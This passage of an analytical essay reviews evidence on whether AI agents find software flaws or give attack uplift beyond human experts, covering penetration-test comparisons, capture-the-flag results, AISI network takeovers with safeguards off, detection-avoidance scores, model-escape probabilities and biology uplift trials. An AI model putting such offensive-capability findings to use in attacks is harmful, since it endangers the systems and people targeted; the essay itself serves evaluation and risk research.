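| 11 | Codex scaffold, GPT-5 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent scaffold, GPT-5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

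The mixed-model version beat nine of the ten professionals. Its position doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since it would have come second on severity alone and third on either complexity or the number of valid findings. GPT-5 came seventh, eleventh or last depending on its scaffold, the software around the model. If the study had tested only CyAgent, every professional would have outranked the AI.

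The cost advantage is smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 an hour for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour. That was still cheap compared with the participants, who earned up to $200 an hour, but neither AI figure includes the cost of the staff who watched the agents the whole time.

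Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a remote-access device. ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces, so it missed this attack, reported some minor problems with the same device and moved on. It also raised more false alarms than the professionals, and once mistook a redirect to a login page for a successful login.

ARTEMIS also found a flaw that all ten professionals missed. Six of them had broken into a server through its management page, but an older server with the same weakness used encryption so outdated that modern browsers wouldn't load the page. The professionals gave up on the older server, while ARTEMIS, which worked from the command line, got in. Finding this flaw clearly didn't require an AI, since any of the professionals could have used the same ordinary command-line tool, and presumably would have if they had thought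 of it.

Another difference was in following up leads. One of the best professionals noticed a directory server that looked worth investigating and never went back to it. ARTEMIS would have assigned a sub-agent immediately, and it ran as many as eight at once. The Build credited the same kind of patience for the PostgreSQL discovery, but a larger human team could match this advantage.

Together, the ten professionals found 49 different flaws, compared with nine for the best AI agent. Most of the 49 turned up in only one or two people's reports, so one expert, or even several, missing a flaw is weak evidence that experts in general would miss it. The group cost $20,000 and the best agent's full run cost $944. The same money would have paid for about 21 runs, but nobody knows how many different flaws those runs would have found.

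The study's ten hours was short, since most penetration tests last a week or two. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions that they would normally have blocked. Lin and colleagues say that the sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests, and they don't describe blind scoring. They also don't say whether the professionals could use AI models, so it isn't clear which baseline the professionals represent. According to an appendix, the team designed a second version of the scaffold after comparing an agent's approach with one professional's on this network. If that version was the one that placed second, it had an advantage that the professionals lacked.

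### Hacking contests in 2026

Contests offer much larger samples. In a capture-the-flag contest, the organisers plant flaws in practice systems, and a team proves it has exploited one by submitting a hidden piece of text. A model's result can depend heavily on the contest. In March 2025 Anthropic's Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges in one contest and came 30th of 161 teams, but three weeks later it solved none at PlaidCTF, which was harder.

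Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on a 2026 analysis of 958 human teams and 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of the human teams. But the AI teams' advantage in solving challenges shrank from 3.2 times across all teams to 1.69 times among the top 5%, and the best human team beat the best AI team. If that pattern holds outside contests, AI helps less skilled hackers most, and some people can still match AI.

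Teams chose whether to use AI, though, so the two groups may already have differed in skill. In the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. If strong hackers are more likely to use AI, a simple comparison overstates how much the AI helped. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) avoids part of this problem by running four autonomous agents on the same new challenges that 41 people attempted at a live event, so the agents' results don't depend on who chose to use them.

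A deeper limitation of contests as evidence about AI-only findings is that organisers design the challenges for people to solve within hours or days. A contest can show that agents have caught up with people, but it is very unlikely to contain a flaw that people couldn't find.

### Estimates of how long an expert would take

Recruiting experts is expensive, so many evaluators instead estimate how long an expert would take. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses these estimates to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

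AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human times for those. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI therefore has the least human timing data for the tasks that matter most in judging the newest models.

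Estimates for a single task can also differ a lot. AISI built a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours, but AISI estimated 20 hours when it later reported Mythos Preview's results on the same network.

This matters less for trends than for comparisons with people. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. If every human time were too high by the same proportion as 20 is to 14, the trend line would be off by

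4.7 × log₂(20 ÷ 14) ≈ 2.4 months,

and the doubling time wouldn't change at all. But anyone deciding whether a company could have hired someone to do the same work would have the price wrong by 43%, even if the expert succeeded.

Studies differ in how much they measure human performance. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that involved ten security professionals. The study found that the best models it tested succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours. *BRIDGE* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to act as an expert analyst and estimate how many minutes a human would need for each challenge. This is cheap, but it doesn't measure any human's performance.

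Even an accurate measure of how long people take to solve a challenge leaves out much of the work of finding an unknown flaw. People who attempt a challenge know that it contains a flaw and that they can stop when they find it. Someone auditing OpenBSD doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and may spend months reading code that turns out to be fine.

### Judging a flaw after someone has found it

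Another substitute is to show experts a flaw and ask whether they could have found it. Mozilla made this kind of judgement when it concluded that none of its 271 bugs was beyond an elite researcher. The problem is hindsight, because checking a flaw that somebody points out is much easier than finding it.

Suppose a program has 2,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw. An expert who studies that function for two hours has a 90% chance of noticing the flaw. If the expert is shown the function afterwards and asked whether the flaw was findable, they will say yes. But giving every function the same attention would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. An expert with 200 hours could study only a twentieth of the functions, and would have a 4.5% chance of finding the flaw.

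Real experts would do better than this, because they don't choose functions at random. But they also use experience to judge which code is probably safe, and the flaws that survive for decades tend to be in code that everyone thought was safe.

Lin and colleagues tested how much knowing where to look helps, although on an AI rather than on people. They chose four flaws that the professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version hints at five levels of detail, with up to two hours for each attempt. It found all four at least once, but found one, in a login page, only with the most detailed hints. With the vaguest hints, such as only the name of the machine, it kept submitting other findings and rarely found the right one. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent had the technical skill to exploit these flaws but had difficulty spotting them.

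An evaluator who had only seen the agent succeed with detailed hints might have said that it "could" find all four. That would have been true in the same sense as when an expert reads about a published flaw and says that skilled people could have found it. Such verdicts are decent evidence that people can understand a flaw, but weak evidence about whether anyone would have found it within a realistic budget.

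The same caution applies to claims that AI models can match each other's findings. AISLE pointed small models at roughly the right code, which gave them much of the help that a human expert gets from hindsight.

### When people use the AI

Uplift studies also need human controls. Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers who described several ways even a careful trial can give misleading results.

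Researchers can't recruit a representative sample of criminals, so they use students or professionals, whose skills and motives differ from a real attacker's. The studies that the interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants, and the smallest had fewer than 20.

Participants also differ in how well they use AI. A beginner may gain nothing from a model today but a lot after six months of practice, so a trial with untrained users can underestimate what the same model will soon enable. Researchers can test participants' AI skills beforehand, train the participants, or spread skilled users evenly across the groups. The right choice depends on whether the study measures what people can do now or what they could do with practice.

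The model may change during the study. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity trial noticed that a model had started refusing many more requests after an update, and the team could no longer use the earlier version. If some participants use the old version and others the new one, the trial is no longer testing a single model. The interviewees want developers to guarantee that a version will stay fixed throughout a study.

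Control groups may also use AI secretly. In a drug trial, participants usually can't get the drug elsewhere, but anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. Suppose 12% of people succeed at a task without AI and 30% with it. If a third of the control group secretly uses AI, the control group's success rate rises to

(2/3 × 12%) + (1/3 × 30%) = 18%,

and the measured uplift drops from 18 points to 12. Paying people for good results makes them try harder, as real attackers would, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Some researchers block AI websites or hand out restricted laptops. Others let participants admit to cheating afterwards without a penalty, so that they can exclude the data.

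Participants inevitably know whether they have an AI model, and that knowledge may affect how confident or persistent they are. Researchers can still hide group assignments from the people who score the results. Whether the effect on persistence is an error depends on the study's purpose, since real attackers also know when they are using AI.

A trial that RAND ran for AISI shows several of these problems. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave half of 157 participants access to leading models between September 2025 and January 2026. Uplift in completing a whole attack was mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. The novices gained most on the first steps,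 which suggests that the AI helped them more with getting started than with the later steps. Half of the participants with AI access ran into refusals, so models without safeguards might have helped more.

### What a null result can prove

When a human control group fails to find a flaw, the failure is informative only about people of similar skill, with similar tools and a similar amount of time. All ten professionals missed the older server that ARTEMIS broke into. If each of them had a 26% chance of finding it, all ten would still have missed it about 5% of the time:

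(1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 0.05.

If ten professionals all fail to find a flaw, the share of professionals who would have found it could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 people, all of whom failed. Even then, the result would apply only to ten-hour searches. Someone with two weeks might routinely find a flaw that nobody finds in ten hours, and the definition of an AI-only finding covers any search that somebody could feasibly pay for.

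A success is much more conclusive than a failure. If one person finds the flaw without using AI or being told where to look, it isn't an AI-only finding, however many others missed it. Human controls can therefore disprove a claim that only AI could have found a flaw, but they provide only weak evidence for it. They can still support a weaker claim, such as that a typical penetration test would probably miss the flaw.

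Null results in uplift trials are weak evidence for a similar reason. Suppose a trial has 40 novices in each group, and 30% succeed without AI and 48% with it. The 18-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to +39 points, so it isn't statistically significant but is compatible with a very large effect. This is why Vaccaro and colleagues reject "no significant difference" as evidence of safety.

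A trial also can't detect much uplift when the task is too hard for everyone. Almost nobody succeeded at the harder attacks in the RAND trial, with or without AI. That was evidence that chatbots of the time didn't make these participants capable attackers in eight hours, but it couldn't show how close anyone came to succeeding.

The answer changed within months. Sperisen and colleagues tested Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, on the same challenges, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With simple instructions and very little human help, it solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The 2025 trial's findings may have been accurate for people using chatbots, but anyone who relied on them in mid-2026 to judge what novices could do would have been badly wrong.

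The agents' success also doesn't show that only AI could have achieved these results. RAND's participants were novices and technically skilled people, some with a background in cybersecurity, but the study was designed to measure attackers below expert level. Without a control group of experts on the same challenges, the comparison shows that an agent can now do what these participants could not, but it doesn't show how long a professional would have needed.

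## Whether earlier AI models could have found them, and whether they count as existing tools

Comparing a new AI model with older ones is much easier than recruiting experts, because anyone with access to the models can run them on the same code. Within ten days of the Mythos Preview announcement, two security firms had tested other models on two of the flaws Anthropic showcased, a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. One firm reported that small, cheap models could do much of the same analysis, while the other reported that even leading models couldn't find the flaws without very revealing hints.

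### Two tests of the same flaws

Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports the result in favour of small models. AISLE, where Fort is chief scientist, took the faulty function out of FreeBSD and asked eight models to look for vulnerabilities in it, explaining what the function does and where its input comes from. Each model got one prompt and no tools, and all eight detected the flaw. Most were open models, and all were cheap to run. The smallest cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

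The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One of the eight models explained it fully and another explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, judged the OpenBSD code robust. Fort concludes that skill at security work is "jagged", meaning it doesn't rise smoothly with a model's size or price.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test of five models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Semgrep gave each model the whole file that contained a vulnerability, asked the model to find it, and repeated this eight times. It then ran the test again with only the vulnerable function.

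| What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One function with context or hints (AISLE, 8 models) | All 8 models detected it | 1 model explained it fully |
| One function (Semgrep, 5 models) | The three leading models identified it in all 24 tries | Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6-plus each explained it fully in 1 of 8 tries |
| The whole file (Semgrep, 5 models) | The right function was the main finding in 2 of 40 tries | The right function was the main finding in 1 of 40 tries |

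The two firms' results conflict much less than their headlines do. Both found that these models can usually recognise the FreeBSD flaw when shown only the function that contains it, and that the OpenBSD flaw is hard to recognise even then. The firms disagree about which of these tests resembles a real search.

Isolating the function for the model completes much of the task in advance. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compares what remains to "distinguishing a needle from a single straw". Hints narrow the task further. For example, AISLE's prompt for the OpenBSD flaw suggested what kind of arithmetic problem to consider.

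Fort accepts that the results are an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in a fully automatic search, but argues that a good scaffold narrows the search anyway, by picking out suspicious functions and prompting the model with specific questions about each one. That is a fair description of how such systems work, but AISLE's test started after the search had been narrowed, so it couldn't show whether cheap models can do the narrowing too.

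Semgrep's whole-file test is closer to what Anthropic did, since each copy of Mythos Preview also started from one file. But the test used only eight tries. A model with a 10% chance of finding a flaw on each try would fail all eight about 43% of the time (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43), and would almost certainly find it in fifty tries. Semgrep points out that needing ten runs of an open model isn't much of a drawback if each run costs a tenth as much.

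Semgrep also didn't include Mythos Preview among the five models it tested. Anthropic spread its OpenBSD search over many files, so the published figures don't show how often Mythos Preview would have succeeded in eight tries at the right file. Semgrep's test is decent evidence that the five models rarely find these flaws, but it doesn't measure how far behind Mythos Preview they are.

### False alarms on repaired code

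Two days after the Mythos Preview announcement, AISLE added a check that a reader had suggested. It gave six of its models the FreeBSD function from before and after the fix, running each model on each version three times. The models reported a vulnerability in all 18 runs on the flawed version and in 12 of 18 on the repaired version.

This makes the original result weaker evidence, because a model that called every function vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight. Three of the six models reported a flaw in both versions every time, so their verdicts did not distinguish flawed code from sound code. Their explanations still have some value, because they identified the actual mistake in the flawed version. Most of the false alarms on the repaired version relied on an incorrect argument about negative numbers. Only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six runs.

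False alarms matter more as the search gets wider. Suppose a project has 5,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model flags every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones. Reviewers would get about 3,300 false reports and ten real ones. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably much lower, since a newly repaired function still looks a lot like a flawed one. But even a 5% rate would produce about 250 false reports, or 25 for each real flaw.

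Fort argues that a thousand adequate detectives who search everywhere will find more than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. This is plausible only if real findings can be separated from false alarms with little effort. Fort agrees, and sees the false alarms as a reason to care about the whole system, including the part that checks findings.

### AISLE's full system

AISLE's main reply to critics is that they should compare Mythos Preview with its full system, rather than with a bare model answering one prompt. This seems reasonable, since Mythos Preview also worked inside a scaffold. Since mid-2025, AISLE's system, using models from several companies, had found 15 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL that received official numbers, some in code more than 25 years old. It had also found five in curl.

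These discoveries came before the Mythos Preview announcement and are better evidence about earlier models than the eight-model test is, but they don't show that AISLE would have found the flaws Anthropic found. AISLE later reported that its system had rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models, but it did not report rediscovering the OpenBSD flaw. Fort also says the system works partly because of the security expertise of the people who built it.

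AISLE's strongest result against Mythos Preview is on curl, where Anthropic's model found one low-severity flaw. The maintainers fixed it, and AISLE says its system then searched the repaired code and found six more vulnerabilities that received official numbers. Critics pointed out that AISLE had been scanning curl for months, while Mythos Preview had one attempt. AISLE answered that it had also searched the repaired code only once.

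Another AI system found six flaws in curl that Mythos Preview had missed. But nobody ran the two systems in the opposite order, and Mythos Preview might also have found several new flaws if it had gone second.

Both firms sell security tools and drew conclusions that suit their products. AISLE sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, and concluded that the system matters more than the model. Semgrep sells a code scanner, and concluded that models do best when conventional rules first pick out suspicious code. This is no reason to dismiss either test, since AISLE published its transcripts and Semgrep published its scores for each try. But neither firm had much reason to design a test in which an Anthropic model did everything well by itself.

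### Nine bugs and the problem of memory

*Will It Mythos?* (2026) describes a benchmark by a programmer who suspected that Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview because of its running costs. The benchmark uses nine bugs that Anthropic credits the model with finding. Each tested model gets the name of the file to examine and can read the rest of the project, but gets no hint about what is wrong.

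The benchmark has several safeguards against contamination. The bugs all became public after the dates when the models' training data is believed to end. Each model works on a fresh copy of the code from before the fix, without the project's change history, so it can't look up the repair there. The models did have network access and could have searched for the published bug reports, but the benchmark's author saw no sign that any did.

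All the models did worse than the author expected. Google's open Gemma 4 found four of the nine bugs without a false report, which matched GPT-5.5 and beat Google's leading commercial models. One of the four was a hard bug that only Anthropic's Opus had found before. But Gemma 4 got extra attempts because the software running it kept crashing, while most models had one run per bug. With one run on each of nine bugs, a score of four is compatible with a true success rate from about 14% to 79%.

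Two choices about which bugs to include bias the comparison in opposite directions. The set contains only bugs that Mythos Preview found, which makes the other models look worse because it leaves out any they would have found and Mythos Preview missed. But the set also excludes bugs that Opus 4.7 couldn't understand when pointed directly at them. This removes any that were entirely beyond the older models and makes those models look better.

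Mythos Preview might not find all nine bugs again either, just as Park and Yun's AI system often missed bugs that versions of it had found before. An older model that finds four of the nine in one run could therefore be closer in ability to Mythos Preview than it looks. Even so, the author ended up thinking that some of the bugs were extremely hard to find, which gives some credence to Anthropic's claims.

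Contamination tends to favour the newer model when people compare old and new ones. Suppose a flaw became public in April, the older model's training data ended in January, and the newer model's ended in June. Only the newer model could have been trained on the answer. A fair test needs flaws that became public after both dates, so it goes out of date with each new model.

The choice of vulnerabilities can greatly affect a model's score. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's autumn 2026 model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, but only 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model may have scored higher on the original partly because it remembered those vulnerabilities from its training. The newer ones may also be harder, and the two scores alone can't separate these explanations.

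A model can still get a problem wrong after seeing the answer in training. AISLE also tested more than 25 models on a short, well-known exercise in which the code looks vulnerable but isn't. Fort thinks the exercise is almost certainly in the training data of large models, yet many of them got it wrong, including several much larger than the open models that got it right.

### From no successes to success every time

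The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides the clearest example of a gap between an older model and newer ones. It reports that both OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

AISI's earlier simulated network, which Mythos Preview was the first model to take over, contained a weak route that the designers had planted. Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted route. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of about 15 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost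 of $429.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the public couldn't get the same results directly. No one was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. These conditions make the results less informative about attacks on real companies. They matter less for comparing the models, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol worked under the same conditions.

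A moderate improvement can take a model from no successes to success every time, which looks like a new kind of ability. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and a single failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack in about 1% of runs (0.8^20 ≈ 0.01). At 99% per step, it does so in about 82% of runs. Real models can retry some steps, so this arithmetic is only a rough guide.

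Results on shorter tasks fit this explanation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security firm Irregular, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol already succeeded in 85% of attempts at short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra. On short tasks in attacking networks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. At avoiding detection, they scored 51% and 52% respectively. GPT-6 Astra's lead was larger in the rest of the evaluation.

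Some evidence also suggests that the models have begun using methods that human professionals already use. Constantin writes that in Zero Energy the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its simulated networks before.

If two models get the same task, tools and budget and only the newer one succeeds, the scaffold alone can't explain the success, and the older model by itself isn't an adequate substitute. Skilled people might still have succeeded, and so might the older model with a better scaffold, more attempts or human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, but the researchers at Calif used it to find one of the PHP flaws.

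### Which models belong in the baseline

An older model counts as an existing tool only for people who can use it. Anyone who has downloaded an open model such as GPT-OSS-120b can keep using it, so it counts for almost any attacker. Mythos Preview was available only to selected partners in April 2026, so it was not an existing tool for a criminal group at that time. A public model with working safeguards is in between, because an attacker may or may not get past them.

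Even for models that everyone can use, evaluators have to choose between a pre-AI baseline, which leaves them out, and a post-AI baseline, which includes them. Murray and colleagues use a pre-AI baseline and base their estimates mostly on how often such attacks happened in the past and on case studies of real incidents. This baseline stays the same when a company releases a new model, so risk estimates from different years are comparable. But it gets harder to check over time, because more of the recent incidents involve attackers who used AI.

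A post-AI baseline is the natural choice for predicting what releasing another model will change. If criminals can already download a model that finds the same flaws, withholding a new one will do little to stop them, and evaluators using a pre-AI baseline would attribute harm to the new model that the old one already made possible. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with other available models can be valuable for this purpose, but warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily let the total risk from AI grow exponentially.

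*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Alaga and Chen, centres on the same warning. When the baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, it rises with every release. Each new model may then look safe because it adds little risk beyond the previous one, while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose criminals carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year without AI, developers consider a model safe to release if it raises the current number by no more than 10%, and each release raises it by exactly 10%.

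| Releases so far | Attacks per year | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 8 | 214 | 10% | 114% |
| 24 | 985 | 10% | 885% |

All 24 releases pass, and attacks are almost ten times as common as before. A developer that looked only at the third column would see no change. A limit of ten extra attacks per release, instead of 10%, would slow the growth, but attacks would still reach 340 after 24 releases.

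The example makes the pessimistic assumption that defences stay the same. If defenders use each new model to fix flaws, as Mozilla did, the number of attacks could level off or fall even though each model gives attackers some help. Comparing each model with the previous one can't show whether this happens, because it depends on the total number of attacks.

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they are using, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it gets too high. Stating the baseline would take very little effort. Even the industry's own definitions can leave it unclear. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a model with heightened marginal risk as "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools", which leaves room for disagreement about whether last year's AI model is an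 existing tool.

### Measuring risk against competitors

Some companies' policies go further and allow for comparison with a rival's model. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, in which AI developers say how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, found that at least six of these frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to such comparisons. The six belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Under such a policy, a company might weaken its own protections if a competitor released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

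There is a sensible argument for this. Suppose a company spends heavily on stopping criminals from misusing its model, and a rival releases an equally capable model with no protections. Criminals can switch to the rival's model, so the company's protections prevent few attacks. They still cost money and sometimes get in the way of legitimate users, who may switch as well. If the company loses enough business, more of the world's AI use ends up with the careless rival. To limit the damage, OpenAI's framework also required OpenAI to confirm rigorously that the rival's model was that dangerous, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

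Williams and colleagues find the argument intuitively reasonable but doubt that its assumptions hold. Criminals would have to know that the riskier model exists, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely, because one model may be good at something the other does badly.

Other risks grow with the number of people who use a model, whatever competitors do. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same flaw puts more people in danger. A second model also raises the risk that some model escapes human control. If each of two models independently had a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one did would be 1.99%, nearly twice the chance for one model.

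A company also has to find out what its rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it. The dispute between AISLE and Semgrep suggests that the first task is difficult. They tested publicly available models on two known flaws and still published opposite headlines. Companies can have trouble assessing even their own models. Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still determining whether the model needed them. A company that wants to cut costs also has a motive to overestimate its rival's model and underestimate the protections around it.

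Even with accurate assessments, the least careful company could end up setting the standard for everyone. Other industries also compare risks with an existing level, but usually to keep standards up. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

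The comparison can also make a large risk seem to be nobody's responsibility. A commenter in the forum discussion *marginal risk is bs* gives a deliberately oversimplified example in which three companies try to build a superintelligent AI. The numbers fit an 80% chance of success for each company and a 90% chance of catastrophe if any of them succeeds. The total risk is about 89% with three companies and about 86% with two, so each company can truthfully say that it adds less than three percentage points.

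Courts have faced a similar problem with asbestos. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can correctly argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold all five operators liable anyway.

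## What controlled trials in biology show

In biology, uplift trials usually compare people who have the internet and AI models with a control group that has only the internet.

### Why the control group gets the internet

Much of what a beginner would need to know about dangerous biology is already in textbooks, papers and videos, so a chatbot that repeats it may offer nothing beyond what a search engine does. Gupta and colleagues list a 2023 classroom exercise in which chatbots provided relevant information that people could misuse. The exercise had no controlled comparison, so it couldn't show how much of the information the students would have found without the chatbots.

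Researchers give the volunteers safe tasks and randomly assign each volunteer to one of the two groups. If volunteers chose their own group, the most ambitious ones might all choose the AI group.

Two studies in early 2024 compared people working with and without a language model. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked teams to plan a hypothetical biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model too. They found no significant difference between the plans. Gupta and colleagues report that the exercise had 15 teams and a p-value of 0.64, so chance alone would often produce a difference that large. OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and let some of them use GPT-4. With the model, accuracy was 0.88 points out of ten higher for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.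 Both studies scored written work, and the models they used are now long out of date.

An internet-only control group is a pre-AI baseline, so comparing against it shows how much AI models have added in total. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic similarly measures uplift against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023.

An internet-only baseline is getting harder to recreate because search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, which researchers have to block or tell participants to avoid. The control group also usually represents somebody working alone. A person with a friend in a biology department would do better without AI and presumably gain less from it.

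### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. After everyone had taken the same four-hour course on using AI, the researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block some biology questions.

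The participants attempted five basic laboratory tasks with low-risk materials: a warm-up, three core tasks and an extra task. The instructions gave the goal of each task but no method. The core tasks were proxies for some of the skills needed to make a virus. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded at all three, compared with five of the 76 without it.

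| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| First core task | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Extra task | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

Every interval includes 1, the value for no difference between the groups. The interval for the main outcome is so wide that AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6.

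The scientists who scored the participants' work didn't know which group it came from. The researchers blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network, and only four people in that group reported using AI occasionally. Leaving those four out changed none of the conclusions.

The trial's main weakness was that few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher success rate, 7.8% to 6.6%.

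After seeing the results, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Combining the tasks makes the estimate more precise because it uses many more successes and failures, but the model assumes that AI has a broadly similar effect on different tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account by the nonprofit that ran the trial, concludes that AI probably didn't have a large effect. That seems right for those participants and AI models, though the interval includes a doubling of the likelihood of success.

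The best evidence that AI helped comes from the first core task. The AI group finished it about six days sooner on average and typically needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. However, the researchers tested four tasks separately and didn't adjust for this. Four independent tests at that level give at least one false positive about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 0.19).

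People with AI also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. These results are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the steps follow one another and a group that is ahead at one will usually be ahead at the next. They still suggest that AI helped beginners get started, as it did for the novices in RAND's trial of cyberattacks.

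### Written and computer-based tasks

A study published the same month found a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

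The 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. If half the control group's answers had been correct, the same odds ratio would have raised accuracy to 81%.

Ten of the study's 57 participants came from fields such as English and philosophy. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and not using it. Alternating is a reasonable way to allow for differences between people, but most of the evidence about written questions comes from only those ten. The other 47 had scientific or engineering backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one longer task, either with or without AI.

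Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On a test about practical work with human pathogens, novices scored 10% with the internet and 41% with AI, while experts with the internet scored 31%. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, experts scored 33% and novices with AI scored 25%.

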